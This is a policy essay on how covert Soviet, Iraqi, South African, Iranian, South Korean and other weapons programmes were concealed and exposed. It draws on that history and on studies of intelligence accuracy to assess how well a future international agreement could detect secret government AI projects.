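Biopreparat's cover story depended on the listener's clearance, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. It told the public that its institutes did civilian work, and about 15% of the work was civilian. It told staff with some clearance that the institutes were developing defences against germ weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, that was 30 people out of 4,200.

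Many others must have guessed that they were making weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But those who guessed didn't necessarily know that a treaty forbade it. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that it had taken effect but didn't print the articles containing the ban. Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it.

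An AI agreement could make this harder by requiring all governments to publish its full text and teach it to their researchers. This would cost almost nothing, and foreign embassies could easily check that the text had been published.

American agencies had briefly spread the same story about American cheating. After President Nixon ended the US programme in 1969, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. They stopped in mid-1971, when other parts of the government found out. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, doubts that the false reports influenced the Soviet decision. Spreading them was still remarkably risky so soon before the United States signed a treaty with no inspections.

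### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the programme. Workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and failed to replace it. Anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhoods to the south. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes.

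Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten tainted meat. The first public rumours of an accident appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring as more reports came out. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister.

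The analysts had held this evidence for months without knowing it mattered. An AI verification authority could likewise archive satellite images, shipping records and electricity data, even when they show nothing unusual, because a later tip might identify which building and dates to check.

American intelligence agencies were soon fairly sure that spores had escaped from the compound, but not everyone believed them. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to review the evidence. He noticed that much of it was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had seen nothing strange. In 1988 Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible", and the following year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

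Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team then mapped where the victims had been and published the results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran south from the compound, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

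Settling where the anthrax came from took 15 years, and even then experts disagreed about what the compound had been doing. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough that the research could have been lawful and defensive. American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. An AI accident might be even more ambiguous, because investigators couldn't use wind direction to trace a leaked model or an unexplained cyberattack to a building, as they could with the anthrax.

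### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet government kept lying after the defection. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal Kremlin documents from this period. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed sharing some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry gave in. After Britain and the United States formally protested in May, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading summary of the programme. In August the foreign minister's talking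 points still read, "We have no biological weapons."

Officials were therefore deceiving one another as well as foreigners. Gorbachev knew the programme existed and denied it, but he probably didn't know everything about it. Even with a perfect lie detector, questioning a country's leaders about a covert project would reveal only what their subordinates had told them.

Foreign experts visited some of the sites in January 1991. Alibek says that the Soviets covered up the evidence as best they could, but the visitors left more suspicious. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Alibek defected that autumn and supplied more details.

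Even then, the military officials who had run the programme kept their jobs. Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories to inspectors, but its negotiators demanded equal access to American sites and argued over definitions until the talks collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to inspectors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Other governments had a reason to apply pressure once the programme was exposed, but they still couldn't tell whether the work had ended.

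The made-up leak rate of 0.02% per person per month looks far too high for a programme like this. At that rate, 60,000 people would almost certainly have exposed it within a month. Suppose that only people with the highest clearance could have exposed it, and that Vector's share of them was typical. The programme would then have had about 430 such people, and one defection in the 18 years from 1971 to 1989 would mean a leak rate of roughly 0.001% per person per month. At that rate, a 200-person AI project would have about a 10% chance of exposure over four years, compared with 85% at the made-up rate.

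A single programme is a weak basis for any such rate, and the Soviet Union controlled its citizens' travel, mail and jobs more tightly than most governments can. But the example makes it hard to rely on a large staff to expose a project in a country with that much control.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's programme became public through a confession, though other countries had suspected it for 16 years. In August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet satellites had spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence apparently hadn't noticed the site. Within days, American satellites were photographing it, according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of declassified documents.

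South Africa didn't carry out the test but kept working on the bomb. It enriched uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, power stations use uranium with a few per cent, and bombs usually need about 90%. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so a country can plausibly say that its enrichment is peaceful.

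In 1978 American analysts found "persuasive but circumstantial evidence" that South Africa wanted nuclear weapons, but they couldn't tell how well the programme was going. They also predicted that South Africa would continue it in secret even after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, and experts argued for years about whether it was a nuclear test. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, blames the failure to uncover the programme on good concealment and on the low priority that intelligence agencies gave it.

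South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It did not admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993, so for nearly two years it was a member in good standing that had not told inspectors about them.

South Africa cooperated unusually well after it disclosed its nuclear weapons programme. It gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people involved, and let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former staff. The inspectors used old records to recalculate how much uranium the enrichment plant had made each day. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, their result was within 25 kilograms of the declared amount, or about 5% of the highly enriched uranium.

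That was good enough for the IAEA to conclude that it had no evidence of a hidden stock. A 5% margin on the world's 20 million frontier AI chips would be a million chips. Chips should be easier to count than uranium, since none get lost in pipes or waste. But the South African government wanted inspectors to believe it, and an AI authority would most need its count in countries whose governments were not trying to convince it.

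### Iraq's hidden buildings and missing growth medium

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that Israel thought would supply a bomb programme. Hansen describes how the attack delayed Iraq for a few years but led it to continue the work in secret, and how by 1990 the programme was further along than most outsiders realised.

The IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. During the same period, Iraq did secret enrichment work in other buildings on the site. Inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, and Iraq made sure they had no reason to request access.

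Iraq also chose a method few people expected. Its main effort used calutrons, large machines that separate the two forms of uranium with magnets. The United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them because they wasted so much electricity. Western governments were mostly watching for purchases of parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that most countries now use. In April 1991, two months before inspectors found the calutrons, a senior American intelligence official told Congress that knowledge of Iraq's programme was "good at the strategic level".

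An AI verification authority could make the same mistake if it looked only for the equipment that leading companies use. It might miss a project that used older chips, or a method that those companies had rejected as too inefficient, because a state may accept some waste to stay hidden.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. During the war American officials claimed that air strikes had crippled Iraq's nuclear effort, but RAND notes that it turned out to be much larger and less damaged than they thought. As part of the ceasefire, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to let inspectors go anywhere. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That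 September they seized documents on bomb design.

Iraq's biological programme stayed hidden through four more years of these inspections. Iraq claimed that the programme's main factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed. Inspectors visited and were suspicious, but Iraq had removed the most obvious evidence. The inspectors made more progress by tracing imports. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, which would have needed only a tiny fraction of it.

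On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons, but denied loading weapons with them. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored boxes of documents. The inspectors' accounting had forced the July admission before Kamel defected, though he often gets the credit for exposing the programme.

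Inspectors could prove that Iraq was lying without finding the weapons, because suppliers' records didn't match its account. This is encouraging for chip tracking. But the inspectors had the support of an unusually cooperative Security Council, and Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would accept inspections on those terms.

### The Additional Protocol

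Iraq's nuclear programme exploited a weakness in the normal inspection rules. Under a standard IAEA agreement, a government without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. The IAEA could request special inspections at other sites, but it rarely did. It requested one in North Korea in 1993, after samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than the 90 grams it admitted to, but North Korea refused.

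The IAEA's board approved a stronger set of rules, the model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. Governments that accept it must declare much more than their nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material.

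The protocol mainly helps inspectors look for contradictions. If a country declares a centrifuge factory but no enrichment plant, inspectors can ask where the centrifuges went. If dust from a supposedly unused room contains enriched uranium, the government has to explain it.

Governments also have to declare research on making and processing nuclear fuel, even when it uses no nuclear material. This is probably the closest existing precedent for declaring AI research. But the protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research", and it doesn't require governments to declare work on bomb design. An AI agreement with a similar exemption would leave out a lot of precursor research.

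The protocol is also voluntary, so the governments with the most to hide can decline it. Joining an AI agreement would be voluntary too, but the agreement could make broad declarations a condition of access to chips.

### Natanz, Fordow and Iran's design work

Iran hid sensitive nuclear work from the IAEA for nearly two decades. It bought centrifuge technology from a black-market network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Hansen reports that American intelligence learned only in 2000 how far this cooperation had grown. By 2001 the Americans were watching suspicious construction at Natanz, in central Iran. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant there.

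Iran argued that it had broken no rule by keeping quiet about the plant, because its agreement required it to declare a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That argument did not cover its tests of centrifuges with undeclared uranium. Some of those tests took place at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that posed as a clock maker. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there for months and renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors were able to take samples, they still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran eventually admitted the tests.

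While inspectors were visiting Natanz, Iran began building a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, apparently after learning that Western intelligence agencies had found it. A few days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. Iran planned to install roughly 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Fordow had room for about 3,000, which was too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

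Intelligence agencies found both plants before they were running. They had much more trouble finding Iran's weapon design work, which needed no enriched uranium and more closely resembles precursor research.

In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted this design work in 2003. The IAEA did not issue its final assessment until December 2015. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and done some scattered work afterwards, and that none of this work had gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. Much of the evidence consisted of documents that other governments' spies had obtained. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive from a Tehran warehouse, which added a lot of detail about work that had mostly ended 15 years earlier.

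If Iran's nuclear programme is a guide, verifiers could learn about forbidden AI research mainly from stolen or leaked files, perhaps long after the research had finished. Some delay is tolerable under a nuclear agreement, because a bomb design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium. Delay is riskier under an AI agreement, because the chips needed to turn a new training method into a dangerous model might already be running lawful services.

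### South Korea's small experiments

South Korea's secret nuclear experiments are the closest match to small-scale AI research. Most analysts had expected the country to follow the nuclear rules strictly, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. It benefited from its reputation as a responsible nuclear power, and its dispute with North Korea seemed to give it another reason to comply.

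In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to enrich uranium. They had been developing the equipment to separate other elements, which was lawful. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), about 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the work. They produced 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of about 10%, though some reached 77%. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, roughly a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

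The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. South Korea refused both times, as it was entitled to. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and inspectors visited the following month but still couldn't take samples. South Korea kept insisting that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. It admitted the experiments that August, when it submitted its first declaration under the protocol.

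South Korean officials said they learned of the tests while preparing the declaration, The Independent reported. If so, the duty to declare research worked because it made the government question its own laboratory. Officials may also have realised that inspectors would soon be able to take samples and would find the uranium anyway. Either way, the new rules led to the disclosure of an experiment that was far too small to detect by satellite.

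South Korea's plutonium experiment took longer to uncover. In 1982, scientists in Seoul dissolved a small bundle of uranium that had spent 82 days in a research reactor and tried to separate out the plutonium, which amounted to less than a gram. South Korea later reported the bundle to the IAEA as discarded fuel that had never been in a reactor.

Inspectors found two suspicious particles at the site in November 1997. The sampling technique was fairly new, so the IAEA treated the result cautiously and didn't raise it with South Korea for two years. South Korea did not acknowledge any such experiment. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the government admitted the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it took place.

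South Korea's August declaration was also incomplete. Inspectors discovered that laboratories had secretly made uranium metal in the 1980s. South Korea put the amount at about 154 kilograms, but the IAEA couldn't confirm this because the laboratories had closed in 1994. South Korea admitted to a further enrichment experiment, from 1979 to 1981, only after the IAEA asked about information it had found in public sources.

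The consequences were mild. In November 2004 the IAEA's board called the failure to report a serious concern, but noted that the quantities weren't significant and that the experiments didn't seem to have continued (IAEA, 2004).

In an AI version of this case, a dozen researchers at a declared company could, with their director's approval, use lawful equipment for a few forbidden experiments. A duty to declare research might well reveal the experiments if the government was honest and hadn't known about them.

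A comparable AI experiment would be harder to detect afterwards and more serious. The plutonium experiment left particles that inspectors could find 15 years later, while a team that deletes its code and logs may leave no evidence. The board could be lenient because milligrams of uranium are far too little for a bomb, but a small AI experiment can produce the entire method, and anyone who remembers it can use it on a larger cluster.

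### Eight countries compared

The table shows how many years passed from roughly when each activity began until outsiders had solid evidence of it or the government admitted it. Some starting dates are uncertain. South Africa's count begins when satellites found its test site, so it is a minimum.

| Programme | Size | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological | Over 60,000 people | 18 (1971–1989) | A defector |
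| Iraqi nuclear | Thousands of people | About 10 (1981–1991) | Defeat in war, then inspectors and a defector |
| Iraqi biological | One main factory and several smaller sites | About 10 (1985–1995) | Import records, then a defector |
| South African nuclear | Six bombs | At least 16 (1977–1993) | The government's confession |
| Iranian nuclear | Two enrichment plants and a design project | Nearly 20 for the early work, about 3 for Fordow | Exiles, foreign intelligence and dust samples |
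| South Korean experiments | About 14 scientists in the laser work | 22 for plutonium, 4 for laser enrichment | Dust samples and the duty to declare research |
| Libyan nuclear | A few centrifuges and a bomb design | About 8 (1995–2003) | Spies inside the Khan network and a seized shipment |
| Syrian nuclear | One reactor | About 6 (2001–2007) | Foreign intelligence |
| North Korean enrichment | One known plant | About 11 (1999–2010), though others suspected it throughout | Spies inside the Khan network, then the government's admission |

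The size of a programme doesn't predict how long it stayed hidden. The largest stayed hidden for 18 years and one of the smallest for 22. Whether the country had to buy things abroad seems to have mattered more. Libya depended on the Khan network for almost everything, so the CIA and British intelligence could learn about its programme by infiltrating the network. In 2003 they had a ship stopped that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. South Korea's scientists, by contrast, used equipment they already had.

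A covert AI project that needed new chips would be in Libya's position, while one that used a small number of chips from before the agreement would be closer to South Korea's. This is another reason to count existing chips as early and as thoroughly as possible.

Civilian cover was common, and it was most convincing when some of the civilian work was real. Biopreparat made some ordinary medical products, and the Korean laser laboratory separated other elements. Inspectors therefore can't treat a working product as proof of innocence. A company that sells a working medical AI model might also have a few researchers doing banned research.

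Syria had no civilian explanation for its reactor, so it hid the reactor inside an ordinary-looking building with no cooling tower or visible cables. This didn't fool Israeli intelligence, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building in September 2007.

People inside the programmes often supplied the decisive information. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find a hidden nuclear stockpile, and note that even secretive governments such as Iraq's and North Korea's have had high-level defectors. But the two Soviet defectors who revealed the most were senior managers who had spent many years in their programme. A verification authority can offer asylum and rewards, but it can't count on someone that well informed defecting in a programme's first few years, when the information would be most useful.

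A verification body also can't count on governments to share what they find. The IAEA's director general complained in 2008 that the United States and Israel hadn't told the agency about their suspicions of the Syrian reactor in time. By the time inspectors reached the site, Israel had bombed it and Syria had cleared away much of the evidence. An AI agreement could require members to hand over evidence of a covert project within a fixed number of days, but nobody could easily check what a government had withheld.

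## How reliable have inspectors and spies been?

A list of exposed programmes can't show how often foreign governments judged such programmes correctly. A few researchers have tried to measure this by comparing old intelligence estimates with what historians later learned, but they disagree about whether governments more often overestimated or underestimated the programmes.

### Scoring the estimates

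Political scientist Alexander Bollfrass compared how American, British, West German and East German agencies assessed foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, Bollfrass reported that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. Agencies underestimated a programme's progress more often than they overestimated it, by ten to one since the 1960s.

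The article gives neither the number of estimates nor the rules for scoring them. The research concentrated on the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programmes, according to the Belfer Center's summary, *The Half-Lives of Others*. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) explains the method for India and Argentina. The study covers only complete assessments written for senior decision-makers, which excludes most routine reports, and compares each one with later histories.

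Scoring their record takes a lot of judgement. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, but it can't have been much use to anyone planning for an Indian bomb.

*Misunderestimation* (Montgomery and Mount, 2006) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined American estimates for 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, which the paper attributes mainly to the influence of policy.

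Part of the disagreement may come from the dates each study covers. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored 199 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether countries would seek nuclear weapons. An assessment was correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened in time, or worse than even odds and it didn't. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960 and averaged about 87% from 1960 to 1966. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms, with analysts repeatedly expecting countries like Belgium, Canada and Sweden to seek the bomb. Bollfrass's tenfold figure starts in the 1960s, when those mistakes had become much rarer.

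The choice of countries also affects how accurate the assessments appear. Montgomery and Mount studied suspected proliferators, whereas Miller's list includes Albania, Denmark and Hungary, which were easy to identify as not seeking weapons. About two-thirds of the assessments Miller scored from the 1960s predicted that a country would not seek weapons. When few countries cheat, an agency can get a high score by predicting that none will. But analysts in the 1960s were also right 84% of the time when they predicted that a country would seek weapons.

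None of these scores measures the chance of finding a secret facility. An AI verification authority would most need to know that chance, because the facility itself would violate the agreement. In 1978 Argentina secretly began building a plant to enrich uranium, and only about a dozen Argentines knew of the entire project. Bollfrass counts British reports from 1979 and 1980 as accurate because the British judged, probably correctly, that Argentina didn't intend to build a bomb, even though they knew nothing about the plant. American assessments didn't mention it either until after Argentina announced it in 1983. A former Argentine official claims that an American diplomat did ask to inspect the plant, and that the Argentines staged a false visit with everything camouflaged.

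Bollfrass also found some more encouraging patterns. Intelligence estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared sites. Formal commitments also helped, because analysts could learn something from what a government refused to sign. Larger and more complex programmes were harder to judge, and collecting more information about them didn't seem to solve the problem.

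Programmes that relied on imports were also harder to judge, even though suppliers can expose a programme, as Libya's did. Spies who infiltrate a supplier may learn that a programme exists without learning how far it has got, and imports can let a country advance faster than its own industry would suggest. British and American intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan's early purchases and still underestimated Pakistan. Similarly, it might be easier to discover that a government is smuggling in AI chips than to work out how far its AI programme has advanced.

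Agencies also missed things for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. British intelligence had promised six months' warning of a full Indian test, though it said India could prepare a demonstration in secret. Neither Britain nor the United States gave any warning of India's 1974 test. The American post-mortem found that the few reports pointing to a test had received little attention, and that each group of collectors had assumed "the other guy" was responsible for getting hard evidence.

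### The inspection record

Inspectors with strong powers seem to have done better. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind.

| Type of agreement | Strongest system | Main known tests of it |
|---|---|---|
| Promises not to acquire nuclear weapons | Standard IAEA inspections plus the Additional Protocol | Dust samples revealed undeclared nuclear activity at three Iranian sites |
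| American and Soviet (later Russian) arms limits | Data exchanges, on-site inspections and satellites | One serious accusation, that Russia had secretly tested a banned missile |
| Bans on nuclear tests | About 300 sensor stations | The stations detected all six North Korean tests |

IAEA inspectors without the extra powers of the Additional Protocol repeatedly failed to notice secret facilities, missing them in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They seem to have checked declared material well, since no state is known to have tried to divert enough for a bomb from a site under these inspections. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants, and that most countries couldn't build a complete set of them.

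Baker's findings are compatible with Bollfrass's. Many of the underestimates concern countries such as India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so never accepted full inspections. An agency can also misjudge a programme's progress for years and still expose it before the bomb is ready. By one count, seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the treaty as non-nuclear states. None is known to have acquired a weapon while still a member, although North Korea acquired one after leaving.

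The strongest systems have a clean record, but they have faced very few tests. A system with only a 50% chance of catching each serious attempt to cheat would still catch three out of three one time in eight. Governments might have made few attempts because they expected to be caught, which would be a success for the systems, or because few of them wanted to cheat.

Inspectors and spies also aren't independent checks on each other. According to Baker, the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared facilities and depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA can also be slow, and for 2021 it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted both its standard inspections and the Additional Protocol.

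### The false alarm over Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear programme. The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets, and the Energy Department was right. Much of the evidence for mobile germ laboratories came from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence wouldn't let the CIA interview. He later admitted making the story up.

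United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November. By the following March they had visited more than 400 sites and found no stockpiles, and the IAEA had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year.

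The inspections failed to reassure people partly because Iraq had fooled inspectors before. If analysts expect a government to hide things well, finding an empty building is weak evidence that no programme exists. Suppose they begin 90% sure that a programme exists and think inspectors would have a 30% chance of finding it. A search that finds nothing should lower their confidence only to 86%. If they thought inspectors had a 90% chance of finding it, their confidence should fall to 47%. Agencies that had badly underestimated Iraq in 1991 had good reason to assume that inspectors had a low chance of finding a programme.

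Iraq had also destroyed its weapons without witnesses or adequate records, so its accounts never balanced. The kind of accounting that had exposed its germ programme in 1995 now pointed to weapons that no longer existed. Saddam Hussein may have deliberately made this worse by staying vague about Iraq's weapons to deter Iran. Porter, an investigative journalist, puts more blame on a policy climate in Washington in which people took it for granted that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

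Missing AI chips could easily cause a similar false alarm. A government that had scrapped 10,000 chips without telling anyone would look much like one that had hidden them. An agreement should therefore require inspectors to watch chips being destroyed, or at least count the remains.

Bollfrass treats Iraq as a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimation. But that one false alarm helped start a war, so a low rate of false alarms isn't very reassuring by itself.

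### Programmes that nobody found

All of these counts leave out programmes that are still secret, so the nine programmes compared in the previous section can't be used to work out what share of programmes come to light. Nine known programmes imply about one unknown programme if 90% eventually come to light, and about nine if only 50% do.

The known cases also understate how long secrets last. If a government began an experiment in 2015 and hides it for 22 years, as South Korea did with its plutonium work, the experiment won't appear in any table until 2037. Undiscovered programmes also inflate accuracy scores, because a report that a country has no programme counts as correct until somebody finds one.

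Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. Nuclear weapons bring deterrence and prestige only if others know about them, and of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to disclose this. New leaders also tend to reveal their predecessors' secrets. These arguments are reasonable for finished arsenals but weaker for small experiments, which bring neither deterrence nor prestige.

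A government could use a forbidden AI system for hacking, weapons design or further research without telling anyone, and it would have strong reasons to keep it secret while the agreement was in force. A change of government might still expose the project, but perhaps too late to matter.

### Comparing nuclear, biological and AI programmes

How much of this record applies to AI depends on what made the weapons programmes easy or hard to find.

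| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Covert AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Large plants and radioactive particles | Ordinary laboratory equipment, sometimes spores | Chips and their power use, but almost nothing from small experiments |
| People | Thousands for a full programme | From a small team to the Soviet Union's 60,000 | Perhaps 200 today, and fewer as AI does more of the research |
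| Civilian use | Power stations, mostly under inspection | Medicine and vaccines, with no treaty inspectorate | Much of the economy |
| Time needed | Usually many years | Varies widely | Days to months for a training run, possibly years for the research |
| Copying | Easy for designs, impossible for uranium | A small sample can regrow | Hours for a finished model |
| Revealing event | Test explosion | Sometimes an outbreak | Nothing that outsiders would reliably notice |

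Nuclear inspectors have concentrated on uranium and plutonium because producing them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are rare and radioactive. Designing and assembling the weapon is easier and much harder to detect, since it may need only a small laboratory. AI chips are a bit like uranium because only a few factories make them, but they leave no particles behind and have millions of lawful uses. The nuclear record therefore gives some reason to think that limits on large training runs could be verified. Precursor research is more like bomb design, where verifiers have done much worse. Baker is optimistic that rules on training with thousands of specialised chips could be verified after a lot of preparation, but considers algorithms and data harder to track.

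A secret project can stay hidden for years even when many people are involved. The Soviet Union hid one for 18 years, and a dozen people in Argentina hid a far smaller one for about five. A covert AI project would probably be closer in size to Argentina's, particularly if AI systems did most of the work.

A civilian programme can make a secret weapons programme easier or harder to identify. Miller finds that a nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, while Bollfrass finds that intelligence agencies are more likely to mischaracterise countries that have nuclear energy. Both could be right, because a civilian programme brings in inspectors and attention but also provides innocent explanations for what they see. Civilian biology provides similar explanations but doesn't bring in inspectors, which is a large part of why the Soviet biological weapons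 programme was so hard to expose. Secret AI work would be hard to expose for the same reason unless governments agreed to put inspectors in declared laboratories.

Errors about timing would be much more dangerous with AI than with nuclear weapons. At the end of the Second World War, American agencies thought that 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. American intelligence discovered Israel's reactor complex at Dimona in late 1960, at least two years after digging began. Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes two historians who think that finding it even a year earlier might have stopped the project. Discovering a nuclear project two years late can still leave time to act, but an AI project with 10,000 hidden H100s could pass the MIRI draft's training limit in three days.

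Discovering a violation late is worse when what was built is easy to copy. Inspectors can dismantle centrifuges, and a state that keeps the blueprints still has to build new ones. Biological weapons are harder to eliminate because someone can keep a vial. Model weights are harder still, because a copy takes hours to make and runs on any suitable chips. Catching a covert AI project might therefore stop the people involved without ending the danger from the model they had made.

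A test explosion also proves that a country can make a nuclear device. After India's test in May 1974, analysts could see that their earlier reports had been wrong. But the first outward sign of a dangerous AI system might be an unusually good cyberattack or a run of scientific discoveries, and either could have another explanation.

Miller concludes that American estimates became accurate because analysts learned from early failures, and the IAEA got its stronger powers only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb under the old rules. An AI verification authority would find it hard to improve, because it might never find out about its failures, or might find out from a catastrophe. Governments could partly make up for this by hiding practice clusters and measuring how many the inspectors find.

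### A model of the race between hiding and finding

Methods of detection and concealment both improve, and past success is little guide to which will improve faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this competition for states that use AI to help them build nuclear weapons in secret. It doesn't cover covert AI projects, and its results come from a model rather than from observed cases.

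The model gives concealment a score P, which starts at 20, and detection a score D, which starts at 50. Concealment improves smoothly, at a rate that depends on AI progress, towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in jumps, as it historically has after crises. In the ordinary case it gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. The chance of detecting a secret weapons programme is

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D))).

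The chance of detection is nearly 100% at the start, 55% when the scores are equal, and 12% once concealment is 10 points ahead. States attempt a secret programme once every 20 years on average. In some runs, attempts become up to four times as frequent when concealment is far ahead. Allison and Herzog also tried a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises detection by 32 points in six years. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

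| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (doubles in 3 years) | 16% | about 0% | 16% | about 0% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The formula works almost like a switch, so the results depend mostly on how many of the ten years concealment is ahead of detection. With ordinary detection and transformative AI, it is ahead for about 8.9 years. Multiplying that by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90% chance of escaping detection gives the model's figure of 0.4 undetected programmes.

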